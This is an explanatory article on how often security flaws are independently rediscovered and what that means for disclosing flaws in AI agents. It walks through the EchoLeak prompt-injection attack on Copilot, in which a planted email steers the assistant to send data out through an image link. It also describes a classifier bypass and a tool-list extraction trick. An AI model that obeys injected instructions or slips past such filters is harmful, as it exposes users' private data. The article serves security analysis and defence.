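# Vulnerability rediscovery rates and the disclosure of flaws in AI agents

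## The decision that follows the discovery of a flaw in an AI agent

Vulnerability rediscovery is the independent discovery of a security flaw that someone else already knows about. Disclosure means deciding whom to tell about a flaw, when, and in how much detail. Rediscovery matters to that decision because a finder who keeps a flaw secret is relying on nobody else finding it. The same problem now arises for *AI agents*, which are language models connected to tools, files or accounts so that they can act as well as answer questions. Agents read mail, run code and search company records, and an outsider who finds a flaw in one can sometimes use that access for other purposes.

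Most of the vocabulary comes from ordinary software security. A *vulnerability*, or flaw, is a weakness that lets someone make a system do what its owner did not intend. An *exploit* is the working code, text or sequence of steps that uses a vulnerability. A finder can describe the vulnerability but withhold the exploit, and much of the debate about publication is over whether that helps. A *zero-day* is a vulnerability with no public fix.

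### EchoLeak, from report to publication

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant inside Word, Outlook, Teams and the other Office programs. It answers employees' questions by searching their company's mail and documents. Researchers at the start-up Aim Security spent about three months reverse engineering it, and in January 2025 they found a way to steal data through it, which they named EchoLeak. Goldman (2025) reported their account in the *Fortune* article *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*.

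The attack started with an email that looked like a normal business message but contained instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, the assistant's search could pull in that email alongside internal files. The model then followed the instructions, picked out sensitive material and placed it inside the web address of an image. The employee's browser fetched the image automatically, which sent the address and the data in it to the attacker's server. The employee never had to click on anything or even open the email. Ravia (2025), writing for Aim's research team in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, reported that the attack could leak anything in Copilot's working context, including the chat history and any files and messages it had retrieved. Hiding instructions in material an agent reads, so that the agent follows them, is called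 *prompt injection*.

Aim reported the flaw privately to Microsoft's Security Response Center in January. Microsoft attempted a fix in April and found further problems around the flaw in May. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) dates the deployment of the full fix on Microsoft's servers to that same month. On 11 June Microsoft published its advisory and Aim published its research. The flaw is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder, told Goldman that Microsoft had taken five months, which he thought very long for a flaw of this sort. He attributed part of the delay to novelty, because it took time to find the right teams at Microsoft and explain the problem to them.

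The severity scores also reflect the novelty. The catalogue entry reproduced in GCVE (2025) lists a score of 9.3 out of 10 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database. Both rated the attack as easy and requiring no action from the victim, but they disagreed over whether an attacker could also alter data and whether the damage crossed from one security domain into another. Aim would have said that it did, since it saw EchoLeak's central feature as the ability of an outsider's email to direct the handling of an insider's files.

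Aim and Microsoft followed *coordinated disclosure*, in which the finder tells the vendor privately first and publishes later under agreed terms. The months from January to 11 June were the *embargo*, the period when those who know of a flaw agree not to publish it. For most of that time, until the fix in May, EchoLeak was a zero-day. Many finders also set a *disclosure deadline*, the day they will publish whether or not a fix exists. Aim chose instead to wait until Microsoft had finished. A three-month deadline starting in January would have expired in April, before the complete fix.

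The CERT Coordination Center, which has coordinated vulnerability reports since 1988, describes the process more as a loop than a timetable. Whoever holds the information keeps asking what to do with it and whom else to tell, until there is nothing left to do and nobody left to tell. The people involved are the finder, the vendor, sometimes a neutral coordinator, and the *deployers*, the organisations that run the affected system. EchoLeak was a simple case because one finder dealt with one vendor and the deployers had nothing to install.

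### The parts of an agent and the three kinds of flaw

An agent has four parts. The first is the model, which in Copilot's case was OpenAI's GPT-4. The second is the ordinary software around the model, which assembles the text given to it, filters its input and output, and displays the answer. The third is the agent's tools, such as Copilot's search over mailboxes, shared files and Teams chats. The fourth is its permissions, which let Copilot read whatever the employee could read. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, complain that people who test AI systems for weaknesses concentrate on the model and neglect the system around it. EchoLeak illustrates their point, since the attack needed a weakness in nearly every part.

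A *code flaw* is an ordinary programming error in the software around the model. EchoLeak relied on at least one. Copilot had a filter that stripped outside links from its answers, but the filter missed an alternative way of writing the same link. The attack also used a Microsoft Teams service that the browser trusted and that would fetch any address passed to it. The software's maintainers can patch errors like these, and a patch can permanently remove the particular flaw.

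How quickly a fix reaches users depends on where the software runs. Microsoft controls the servers behind Copilot, so it could fix the flaws for everyone at once. VPN Central's *Microsoft Fixes Critical Copilot Flaws That Could Expose Sensitive Data* contrasts this with Windows and Office updates, which administrators usually have to deploy themselves. A coding agent installed on a developer's laptop is closer to the Windows case. Its vendor can release a fix within days, but users can stay vulnerable for weeks if they don't update. The time between a fix's release and its installation is called the *patch gap*, and it is close to zero for a hosted service.

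A *design flaw* is a weakness in how an agent is put together, such as acting with broad permissions on text from strangers. Gruss traced EchoLeak to such a flaw, saying that agents "use trusted and untrusted data in the same 'thought process'". The programmer Willison (2025) calls the dangerous combination the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to text an attacker can write, and a way to send data out. Any agent with all three is vulnerable to this kind of data theft, and Willison considered EchoLeak an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products.

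The company that assembles the agent can fix a design flaw. Customers sometimes can too, by narrowing permissions, although Ravia knew of no administrator setting that would have stopped EchoLeak. Removing one of Willison's three ingredients would in principle fix the flaw completely, but those ingredients also make the product useful. Reddy and Gujral mention reports that Microsoft added options to keep outside messages away from Copilot in some contexts, and observe that Copilot may then miss information the user wanted. Accepting that tradeoff and redesigning the agent is the slow part. The redesign then reaches users like any other update, immediately on a hosted service and after the patch gap on an installed tool.

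Vendors tend to close one attack route at a time, and researchers have kept finding new ones in Microsoft's Copilot. In early 2024 a researcher reported an attack that used an email to make Copilot gather private data and hide it in a link. According to *Trust No AI* (2024), Microsoft fixed it that July. EchoLeak came six months later. In October 2025 a researcher who writes the security blog Embrace The Red reported another route, in which Copilot displayed a web page that loaded a font from the attacker's server. The blog's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* dates the fix to 5 March 2026, 140 days after the report. In June 2026 the security firm Varonis disclosed SearchLeak, which The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* describes as three chained bugs in Copilot's enterprise search. According to UC Today's *Microsoft Closes Critical Copilot Attack Path*,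 the patch closed Varonis's route but left the architecture behind it unchanged. The pattern is not limited to Microsoft. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, a similar flaw in OpenAI's ChatGPT Deep Research, which researchers reported in June 2025 and OpenAI fixed in early August.

A *model weakness* is a flaw in the trained model's own behaviour, which only retraining or added filters can reduce. The weakness behind EchoLeak is that language models do not reliably separate text they should process from instructions they should carry out. Another is susceptibility to a *jailbreak*, an input that makes a model give help it was trained to refuse. Only the lab that trained the model can retrain it, but the agent's vendor, which may be a different company, can add filters. On a hosted service, a filter takes effect immediately,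 while retraining takes much longer. A downloaded model keeps its weakness until users replace the model.

No complete fix exists for model weaknesses, and the filters have a poor record. Microsoft already ran a classifier meant to catch prompt injection, but the EchoLeak email got past it because it was worded as if addressed to a person. Microsoft also issued a fix within two months of researchers reporting a data leak in agents built with Copilot Studio, its tool for making custom agents. The researchers tested the fix and concluded, in an article for the Cloud Security Alliance, that it was mainly a filter that recognised their particular text. On a smaller scale, Embrace The Red found that Copilot refused a plain request to list its tools but supplied the list when asked to write the names into an XML document.

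Prompt injection therefore falls into two of these categories. It is a model weakness that the model follows a stranger's instructions, and a design flaw that doing so can expose the user's private data. Embrace The Red concludes that vendors should assume the model will sometimes be fooled and restrict what the agent can do when that happens.

### Who may hold a flaw, and what they can do with it

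Five kinds of party may learn of a flaw in an agent: an outside researcher, the vendor that sells the agent, the AI lab that trained the model, a government, or a criminal. One company can be both vendor and lab, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT. Each party has some or all of four options: report the flaw to whoever can fix it, publish it, withhold it, or use it. A party can combine these options, as Aim did when it reported a flaw, withheld it from the public for about five months, and then published it.

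A finder's options depend partly on whether the vendor accepts reports of that kind of flaw. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Woods and Li, 2025) examines the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors and reports that 36% had no disclosure channel and only 18% explicitly addressed AI security. Prompt injection was in scope 71% of the time and jailbreaks 27%. Someone who finds a code flaw in an agent can therefore usually report it as an ordinary security flaw, but someone who finds a jailbreak may well face a vendor that does not consider it a vulnerability, and must then choose between publishing it and keeping quiet.

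A vendor or lab that finds a flaw in its own product can repair it without telling anyone, and if the product is a hosted service, outsiders might never learn that the flaw existed. Microsoft now publishes entries for some of these flaws. In its advisory on SearchLeak (CVE-2026-42824), it tells users that they don't need to do anything and gives transparency as the only reason for the notice. Governments can pass a flaw to the vendor or keep it for intelligence work, and the United States has a formal review process for that choice. Criminals can use a flaw or sell it. Commercial firms also have an interest. Microsoft found 31 companies placing hidden instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons so that assistants would remember and recommend their products. None of this was data theft, but it suggests that criminals are not the only people looking for ways to steer other people's agents.

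### Why the answer depends on rediscovery

Secrecy protects users only until someone hostile finds the flaw. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* notes that vendors "have no monopoly on the ability to discover vulnerabilities" in their own products, and CERT/CC's *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* lists a second report of a flaw already under embargo among the standard problems. The decision depends on the *discovery rate*, the chance per day that some other party finds a given flaw. If the rate was very low for EchoLeak, five months of silence did almost no harm to Copilot's users and spared them an attack that anyone could have copied from a blog post. If it was high, the silence left companies exposed to people who already knew about the flaw, when a warning might have led some companies to switch Copilot off.

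Three months of work by a specialist team suggests that few others would find the flaw. But the basic pattern was public and researchers had already found it in product after product, so others knew roughly where to look.

The absence of known attacks is weak evidence about how many people had found the flaw. Microsoft knew of no attacks on customers, and the US cybersecurity agency's assessment in the catalogue entry also gives exploitation as "none". But hostile finders do not report flaws, and attacks on agents can leave few traces. In ShadowLeak, the stolen data left from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's own browser and security software might have recorded nothing. According to Microsoft's documentation as of April 2026, cited by Embrace The Red, changes to Copilot's long-term memory produce no audit log entries.

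The rediscovery rate also depends on what is counted. The routes through Copilot between 2024 and 2026 were different exploits using different code flaws, so a count of code flaws would show no rediscovery among them, while a count of design flaws would show several researchers finding the same one. The first count is useful for deciding how long to keep a particular exploit secret, and the second for judging how much protection is left once the vendor has blocked that exploit.

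An estimate of the discovery rate has to start from ordinary software, where researchers have enough records to measure how often two parties find the same flaw. That baseline then needs correcting, because it mostly describes people searching without much help from AI. By contrast, Embrace The Red's author asked Copilot for ways to make a page load outside material, and Copilot came up with both of the workarounds that the 2025 report described. The corrected figure should then be checked against the cases in which two parties are known to have found the same flaw in an agent. It is reasonable to estimate the rate for a particular flaw only after that check, allowing for the kind of flaw and the effort it took to find. That estimate can then be used to decide how long an embargo should last, how much of the exploit to publish, and how far to trust a lab or government that would prefer to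 say nothing.

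## Choosing a baseline from measured rediscovery in ordinary software

Published figures for how often a second party finds the same software flaw range from under 1% to about 40%. Much of that spread comes from differences in how researchers counted. Some counted duplicate reports that reached a vendor over a few weeks or months, while others followed a private collection of exploits over fourteen years. Someone who has just found a flaw needs the figure measured in the situation closest to their own.

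### Rescorla's doubt and Ozment's count

The earliest of these counts was a reply to an argument that looking for flaws may do more harm than good. Rescorla (2004), in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, reasoned that a flaw found by a well-meaning person causes no break-ins until an attacker finds it independently or somebody discloses it. A patch discloses the flaw to everyone, and many users install patches late or never. If attackers were unlikely to find the flaw by themselves, reporting it could cause more break-ins than keeping quiet about it.

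The argument depends on how many flaws there are. Suppose a product contains 1,000 undiscovered flaws and attackers find 20 at random in a year. Any particular flaw then has a 2% chance of being found. If the product contains only 50, the chance is 40%. Rescorla examined 1,391 flaws found between 1997 and 2002, along with the records of four operating systems, and saw little sign that years of searching had reduced the supply. He concluded that the supply was effectively unlimited and that attackers would rarely find a flaw a researcher had already found. When a correspondent objected that the bugs he found tended to be the ones others would find too, Rescorla conceded that the extent of rediscovery was "certainly an open question which hasn't received enough study".

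Ozment (2005), in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, looked for rediscovered flaws in Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004. The bulletins credit whoever reported a flaw, occasionally two or three parties. Ozment counted a flaw as rediscovered if at least one of two finders, or two of three, stated in a published report or by email that they had worked independently. Of the 182 flaws with a credited finder, 14 (7.7%) met this criterion. The rates for single years ranged from 6.6% to 8.5%.

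This is probably an undercount. Microsoft usually released a patch in less than three months, and finders have little reason to report a flaw that is already patched, so Ozment could see only rediscoveries made in a short period. Microsoft may also have failed to credit some later finders. Where Ozment could establish the dates, the gap between two reports was nine days in one case and about fifteen months in another.

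Ozment also gave reasons to doubt that finders pick flaws at random. They use similar tools and concentrate on the small part of a product that matters most for security. When somebody publishes a new type of flaw, others look for it in every popular program. Attention can also shift to a new kind of target, as it did between August and October 2004, when researchers published 22 flaws in graphics libraries. All of this makes two finders more likely to find the same flaw than the number of flaws would suggest.

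The supply of flaws may also be limited. Ozment traced 39 flaws found over thirty months in the operating system OpenBSD 2.2 and, using two of the statistical models he fitted, estimated that about 4 and 11 remained. He accepted that other models might fit equally well, and he and Stuart Schechter later found that the supply was shrinking more slowly than these estimates implied. The Microsoft count is the stronger evidence. Fourteen cases from one vendor are too few for a general baseline, but they are enough to reject the assumption that rediscovery is negligible.

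### Duplicate reports at software vendors

In *Taking Stock* (2017), Herr, Schneier and Morris assembled a much larger set of serious flaws from the browsers Chrome and Firefox, Google's phone operating system Android, and OpenSSL, a library that encrypts much of the web's traffic. They kept flaws rated high or critical, plus medium ones for OpenSSL. They counted a flaw as rediscovered if at least two different parties had reported it, and counted it only once no matter how many duplicate reports it had.

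| Software | Period | Flaws | Rediscovered | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Firefox | 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL | 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2009–2017 | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

These figures come from the October 2017 revision of *Taking Stock*. The original July version gave 15 to 20%, and that range still circulates. Harvard's Belfer Center, which published the paper, still has a page showing the earlier abstract under a note pointing to the update.

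The main error in the July version came from trusting the label "duplicate" in Chrome's public bug tracker. Google's automated system ClusterFuzz feeds junk data to the browser until something crashes, then files a report. Some of the supposed rediscoveries were ClusterFuzz finding the same flaw twice, and others were one person reporting a flaw more than once. Herr and colleagues rechecked the Chrome duplicates by hand and kept only those that involved two different parties and affected the *stable* release, the finished version that most people use. They also filtered the Firefox records again. The rates for both browsers fell by about three percentage points.

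They still count a flaw that both ClusterFuzz and an outsider found. This seems right, since an attacker can run similar software. In a more typical case, a community member known as SkyLined reported a Chrome flaw on 3 February 2011, and David Westin of Microsoft reported the same flaw eleven days later.

The Chrome figure is more than twice the 4.6% that Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner calculated for the same browser in *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (2013). Their study mainly compared the cost of paying outside finders with the cost of hiring security staff. According to Herr and colleagues, it covered rediscovery briefly and had only anecdotal evidence that Firefox was similar. The 4.6% is still within the range of the later data, in which single-year rates for Chrome, Firefox and Android from 2010 on ranged from 4.4% to 23.3%.

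#### How quickly the second report arrives

Most second reports came soon after the first. In Chrome, a second party had reported 6.9% of all flaws within one month of the first report and 9.5% within three. In Android, the figures were 13.9% and 20.2%, but Google supplied those dates by month only, so "one month" can mean anything from a few days to almost two months. Both rates rose little after three months. Only 10 of Chrome's 195 rediscoveries came more than six months after the first report.

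A flaw that gets through its first three months is not necessarily safe. The count effectively ends when the vendor releases a patch, because anyone who finds the flaw later has little reason to report it. Most of the flaws had probably left the count long before a year was up. The rates that Herr and colleagues describe as the share rediscovered within a year are therefore better understood as the share rediscovered before the patch.

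Some of the early peak may be real, since two people following the same lead tend to find the bug at about the same time. Herr and colleagues also suggest that Chrome's open bug tracker could have drawn attention to similar bugs, so some duplicates may not have been fully independent.

#### Heartbleed and missing records

OpenSSL's 3.5% is almost certainly too low. In 2014, Google's Neel Mehta and the Finnish security firm Codenomicon found the Heartbleed flaw within days of each other, after it had been in the code for more than two years. OpenSSL's records credit only Mehta, so this rediscovery is missing from the count. The 3.5% comes from only two recorded cases among 57 flaws, and adding Heartbleed would raise the rate by half. A person connected with the project also told Herr and colleagues that open-source teams may patch within seven days, which leaves little time for a second report.

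#### An average of easy and hard flaws

The average also hides large differences between flaws. If every Chrome flaw were equally likely to be found again, and finders worked independently, a third party would have found only about 6% of the rediscovered flaws. The actual share was about 20%, and for Android and Firefox it was about 30%. One flaw had eleven duplicate reports. Some flaws are evidently much easier to find than others, although differences in how long they stayed unpatched would account for part of this pattern. Chrome's 10.8% rate is therefore too low for an obvious flaw and too high for an obscure one.

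A flaw's severity may help predict whether it will be rediscovered. Bugcrowd, a company that runs *bug bounties* (programmes that pay outsiders for reporting flaws), gave Herr and colleagues an analysis of its internal records. Finders had rediscovered 16.9% of flaws in the most severe of its five classes, 28.1% in the next class and 25.8% in the third. The obvious explanation is that the worst flaws take more skill to find. Bugcrowd's rates may be high because a bounty sends many people to the same product and some participants submit one flaw under several names to collect more money.

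#### Newer and larger counts for the two browsers

Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues (2023), in *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs*, measured rediscovery again using 25,358 reports for Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, and 6,066 for Firefox. Their data run to September 2022 and include flaws of every severity. They traced each duplicate to the original report, removed repeats by the same person, and excluded Firefox cases in which Mozilla had opened a fuller second report. For stable releases, they found that other parties had rediscovered 8.6% of Chromium's flaws and 9.3% of Firefox's.

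Both rates are lower than those of Herr and colleagues, which weakens the case that milder flaws are easier to find. If Bugcrowd's pattern held for browsers, including milder flaws should have raised the rates. The comparison is inconclusive because the two teams covered different years and cleaned their data differently, but it is a reason not to raise an estimate much for low severity alone.

Atefi and colleagues also report how long patches took, which the other vendor counts lack. The mean for stable releases was 81 days in Chromium and 74 in Firefox. Chromium's *development* releases, the unfinished versions that mostly testers use, had a rediscovery rate of only 4.3%, about half the stable rate. But their mean patching time was 12 days, less than a sixth as long, and they had 198 outside reporters instead of 1,297. Flaws in the development releases were therefore probably easier to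 find, although the percentages alone suggest the opposite.

Another mistake is to count reports instead of flaws, which overstates the rediscovery rate. Chromium's tracker has about 18 duplicate reports for every 100 originals, but the share of flaws with any second finder is much lower than 18%, because a single flaw can account for many of the duplicates.

### RAND's private stock of exploits

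Vendors' records start when somebody reports a flaw, so they cannot show how long a flaw lasts if its finder tells nobody. The best evidence on that comes from *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND Corporation study by Ablon and Bogart (2017). They obtained information on 207 exploits, spanning 2002 to 2016, from a research group that they call BUSBY to protect its identity. Some of BUSBY's researchers had worked for governments, and governments use many of its products.

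Ablon and Bogart dated each exploit's birth to when BUSBY found the flaw and judged it worth exploiting, and its death to when an outsider made the flaw public, if that happened. To identify deaths, three analysts searched vulnerability databases, mailing lists and the wider web, spending 30 to 45 minutes on each flaw. They counted a flaw as dead even if someone had only mentioned it on a mailing list as an ordinary error. Ablon and Bogart define a *collision* as two or more researchers independently finding the same vulnerability, but they could measure only cases where outsiders published flaws that BUSBY already held.

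The estimates cover 127 exploits with a usable start date and a clear status, either still secret or made public by others. These exploits stayed secret for an estimated average of 6.9 years (95% confidence interval 5.4 to 8.8). A quarter became public within 1.5 years and half within about 5, while a quarter stayed secret for more than 9.5. The longer durations are uncertain because only three exploits remained under observation after nine years. About half the exploits were still secret when the data ended, so the average also depends on extending the survival curve beyond the observed data.

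Ablon and Bogart then calculated that 0.87% of a stockpile became public over 90 days, 5.7% over a year, and about 40% over the whole fourteen years.

They looked for features that might predict a long life, including the type of flaw, the platform, and whether the source code was open. None made a statistically significant difference, but with only 63 deaths spread over many categories, they could have detected only a large one. One former manager of exploit developers thought the best sign of a long life was that the flaw belonged to a class others had already searched thoroughly. Nine exploits relied on flaws bought from outsiders. Seven of these died, at an average age of just under a year and a half, which might mean that flaws offered for sale are easier to find, though seven cases are weak evidence.

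#### Weaknesses in the RAND data

All the data came from one anonymous group, BUSBY, with its own skills, tools and choice of targets. The set omits another 20 to 30 exploits for reasons of "operational sensitivity", and RAND published only summaries, so outsiders cannot check whether the omitted exploits were typical. BUSBY also had an interest in the result, because a group that develops exploits for private use benefits if people believe that secret flaws stay secret. Firms with less flattering records had less reason to share them. Readers cannot rule out that BUSBY shaped the data, though its interest doesn't show that it did.

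The inference from the data to the policy question is weaker still. A government deciding whether to keep a flaw wants to know whether its adversaries have found it. Ablon and Bogart had no adversary's records, so they used public discoveries as a stand-in, which they call a "weak assumption". An adversary might search for the same sort of flaw as BUSBY by the same methods, which would make overlap more common than the public record suggests. It might also have different targets.

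The security company Flashpoint pointed out that RAND knew when BUSBY found each flaw but probably not when the second party did. Publication can come months after discovery, so the measured lifetimes are likely to be longer than the time that only BUSBY knew about the flaws.

#### Why a 6.9-year life sits beside 5.7% a year

RAND's two headline figures, an average life of 6.9 years and a 5.7% chance that outsiders find a flaw within a year, look inconsistent. Ablon and Bogart estimated the average life by assuming a constant discovery rate, which is 1/6.9, or 0.145 a year. At that rate, the chance of discovery within a year is 1 − e^(−0.145), or 13.5%, more than twice 5.7%.

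The main reason is that the two figures cover different sets of exploits. The 6.9 years comes from the 127 exploits whose status was clearly alive or dead. The 5.7% comes from a wider set of 192, which also included exploits that had stopped working after the vendor rewrote the code and exploits whose status the analysts could not establish. These two groups made up more than a quarter of the stock in a typical year, and they added to the total but could not count as collisions. Leaving them out would raise the 5.7% to roughly 8%.

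The age of the exploits accounts for much of the rest. Ablon and Bogart simulated a holder who reviews the stockpile once a year and discards any exploits that have become public. After a few reviews, most of the remaining exploits have already survived for some time. In Ablon and Bogart's survival table, outsiders published 26 of the 127 exploits within a year of BUSBY finding them, a loss of 21% after adjusting for exploits that the analysts could not follow for the full year. The survivors' losses were about 10% in each of the next few years. Outsiders probably found the easier flaws first, but the numbers are small enough that Ablon and Bogart considered a constant rate a reasonable fit.

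The 5.7% is also a median. Ablon and Bogart calculated the share lost in each yearly period and took the middle value, so a few years with unusually high losses had little effect on it. The same method makes the 90-day figure look especially low, because short periods often contain no deaths. For 30-day periods, the median was zero. Comparing RAND's 90-day figure of 0.87% with the three-month rates of 9.5% and 20.2% from Herr and colleagues therefore exaggerates the gap, which they call striking. At RAND's constant rate, the chance over 90 days would be about 3.5%.

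The 5.7% is therefore a reasonable figure for the holder of an old stockpile estimating how much of it will become public within a year, but not for someone who found a flaw last week. For a new flaw, the first-year loss of 21% is closer, though it may be somewhat high because the 127 exploits exclude 58 that had disappeared in rewrites, belonged to abandoned products or had an uncertain status. If all 58 had survived their first year undiscovered, the loss would be 14%. A range of 14 to 21% therefore seems the fairest reading of RAND's data for a new flaw.

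### Why the remaining figures disagree

For new flaws, RAND's one-year results look much like the vendor counts, but the agreement is partly accidental because the periods differ. RAND's 14 to 21% accumulated over a full year, whereas Chrome reached 9.5% and Android 20.2% in three months. Over equal periods, people reporting to vendors still rediscovered each other's flaws considerably more often than outsiders rediscovered BUSBY's.

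One reason is that the vendor records count a match between any two finders, including the vendor's own staff and automated tools, while BUSBY was a single holder and a match required an outsider to find and publish a flaw it already held. Ablon and Bogart also suggest that private exploit developers look in different places and use different methods, for example reading code where bounty hunters run automated tests. One developer told them, "I have never cursed a bug bounty for foiling my plans." BUSBY also kept only flaws it judged worth exploiting, while a vendor's list of severe bugs includes many that would be hard to turn into a working attack.

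The finders who matter most are criminals and intelligence agencies that find a flaw and use it quietly, and they appear in neither RAND's data nor a vendor's tracker unless somebody notices the attack. Vendors also lose cases through poor record-keeping, as with Heartbleed, and some fix flaws they find internally without recording them. These gaps all make rediscovery look rarer than it is.

Other errors make rediscovery look more common. Finders follow each other's work, and several people told Ablon and Bogart that when one flaw becomes public, many researchers start examining the same code. Two reports that follow the same public hint are not strictly independent. This hardly matters to a finder deciding how long to keep quiet, since a flaw is just as exposed if the next person was following a hint. But if the finder has left no public trace of their work, the vendor figures may overstate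 the risk.

On balance the omissions are probably larger, and Herr and colleagues also believe their rates are underestimates. Evidence from a real government arsenal is too limited to correct those rates. In 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers published exploits taken from the US National Security Agency. Herr and colleagues note that the leak included five serious flaws, one of which others had already discovered in use and patched. That would be a rate of 20%, but nobody outside the agency knows what share of its stock the five represented.

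### Which baseline to use

An outside finder who reports a flaw to the vendor, as Aim Security did with EchoLeak, is much like the people in the vendor records, while a finder who tells nobody is closer to BUSBY. The percentages below cover different lengths of time, so they need converting to a daily rate before anyone compares them or applies them to an embargo.

| Who holds the flaw | Kind of flaw | Baseline | Source | Main caution |
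|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside finder who has told the vendor | Severe, in widely searched software | 11% (Chrome) to 22% (Android) before the patch | Herr and colleagues | Misses finders who stay silent |
| Outside finder who has told the vendor | Any severity, in an established browser | About 9%, with patches taking 74 to 81 days on average | Atefi and colleagues | Same omission, and browsers only |
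| Participant in a busy bug bounty | Most severe class; next two classes | 17%; 26 to 28% | Bugcrowd, in Herr and colleagues | Period unknown, and some duplicates may be false |
| Skilled finder who tells nobody | Newly found and exploitable | 14 to 21% in the first year, then about 10% a year | Calculated from Ablon and Bogart | One supplier, and only public discoveries count |
| Holder of an old stockpile | Exploits that have mostly survived for years | 6 to 8% a year | Ablon and Bogart, with adjustment | Too low for anything newly found |
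| Anyone | In a small project with poor records | No reliable figure; start from the browser rates | OpenSSL data in Herr and colleagues | The recorded 3.5% omits Heartbleed |

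## Correcting the baseline for searchers who use AI

The newest of the vendor counts, by Atefi and colleagues, ends in September 2022, when few finders had a language model to help. Wordfence, which pays researchers for flaws in WordPress software, began recording AI use in late November 2025. According to its report *The Increasing Role of AI in Vulnerability Research* (2026), the share of submissions made with some AI help rose from 16% in the first full week to about 66% by spring. Researchers report their own AI use, but they have little reason to misreport it because Wordfence pays the same either way. Over the same months, open-source maintainers began to complain that unconnected researchers were sending them the same flaws.

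### What maintainers reported in 2026

The Linux kernel's developers receive security reports on a private mailing list. Willy Tarreau, one of the maintainers, described its traffic in a comment that Willison (2026) quoted and that Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports* dates to March. The list had received two or three reports a week about two years earlier and perhaps ten a week over the past year, an increase Tarreau attributed entirely to "AI slop", meaning worthless machine-written reports. Since January it had received five to ten a day. Most of these were correct, and the team had brought in more maintainers to cope. Every day they also saw "something that never happened before: duplicate reports", in which two people using perhaps slightly different tools had found the same bug.

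Other maintainers gave similar accounts on oss-security, a public mailing list about flaws in open-source software. On 28 April Jeremy Stanley of the Open Infrastructure Foundation wrote of being tempted to assume that any flaw found with a large language model (LLM) is "trivially discoverable by others", which would make an embargo pointless. Clemens Lang (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, replied the next day that Red Hat was seeing independent groups with LLMs report the same issue within the embargo period. On 30 April Greg Kroah-Hartman (2026), who maintains the stable versions of the kernel, added in the same thread that duplicates were reaching the kernel team "within a few days", before developers had merged a fix. On 21 May Douglas Bagnall (2026), who works on the file-sharing software Samba, wrote that the project was seeing "maybe a third of valid security bugs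 being reported more than once".

Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, also complained in May of "different people finding the same things with the same tools", as Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds* reported. The kernel's security team now tells people who report bugs to treat those found with AI as public. The team explains in the Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* that such bugs surface among several researchers at once, "often on the same day".

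Of these estimates, only Bagnall's is a share of flaws, so only it can be compared with the older baselines. Bagnall's figure of a third is about three times the Chrome rate of 11% and one and a half times the Android rate of 22%. But Bagnall gave no count or period, and without an earlier figure for Samba it is hard to say how much the rate has changed there.

Tarreau's numbers allow a rough check on whether heavier traffic alone could explain the duplicates. At seven reports a day and five days to merge a fix, about 35 reports are open at any time. For one new report in seven to match an open one by chance, the kernel would have to contain only about 250 flaws that searchers could find. But the list had been receiving that many reports every five weeks since January, and most were correct. The kernel must therefore contain more than 250 such flaws, so something is probably leading searchers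 to the same ones.

ROI AI (2026), a firm that reports AI-found bugs, disagreed in the oss-security thread on 20 May, writing that it had "seen little evidence" of duplicates. It had sent a dozen or so reports to one major project, and nobody had yet called any of them invalid or duplicate. If a third of flaws had a second report, about a quarter of all reports would be repeats, and a batch of twelve would contain no repeats only about 3% of the time. The firm's experience would therefore be fairly good evidence against Bagnall's figure if the project had finished checking the batch, but it may not have. ISC's *Prepare for more frequent BIND security updates* (2026) describes reports about BIND, software that translates internet names into addresses, arriving at more than ten times the historic rate.

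Many of the reports are also invalid, so their volume is a poor guide to rediscovery. *Brace for Upgrades* (Špaček, Lexis and colleagues, 2026) puts the valid share below 10% for BIND and at about 5% for PowerDNS, a similar program. Confirmed flaws still increased. BIND's maintainers catalogued 8 in all of 2025 and 11 in 2026 by 20 May, and PowerDNS went from 8 to 30 over the same periods. The slides also list independent rediscovery as a risk to embargoes ("If LLM found it once …"), but they give no count of it.

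### The Dirty Frag embargo

In May 2026 a second finder did end a Linux embargo early, though without using AI. Hyunwoo Kim had reported Dirty Frag, a pair of kernel flaws that together let an ordinary user take full control of a machine. Kim and the Linux security team agreed to keep the flaws secret until 12 May while developers prepared patches. On 7 May someone outside the embargo published a closely related exploit, Copy Fail 2, and Kim then released Dirty Frag's details before the patches were ready. iTnews' *Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure* reported that the second finder, a developer called Trevor, did not know about the embargo and had spotted the weakness in a public commit (a recorded code change).

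Administrators could block both attacks by switching off parts of the kernel, but this also disabled IPsec, which many organisations use to encrypt network traffic. The vulnerable code behind Copy Fail 2 dated from January 2017, and more than nine years later two people had working exploits for it in the same week.

The timing probably wasn't a coincidence, because researchers had published Copy Fail, a flaw of the same family, at the end of April. Ozment had noticed twenty years earlier that publishing a new type of flaw sends people looking for more of them. The commit gave Trevor another lead. Dirty Frag is therefore good evidence that an embargo can fail within days when developers leave public traces, but it is not evidence of rediscovery by AI. AI may make such failures more common, since a model can read commits as they appear. Bagnall similarly said that LLMs make it easier to build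 an exploit from a patch or an announcement.

### Why the same tools find the same flaws

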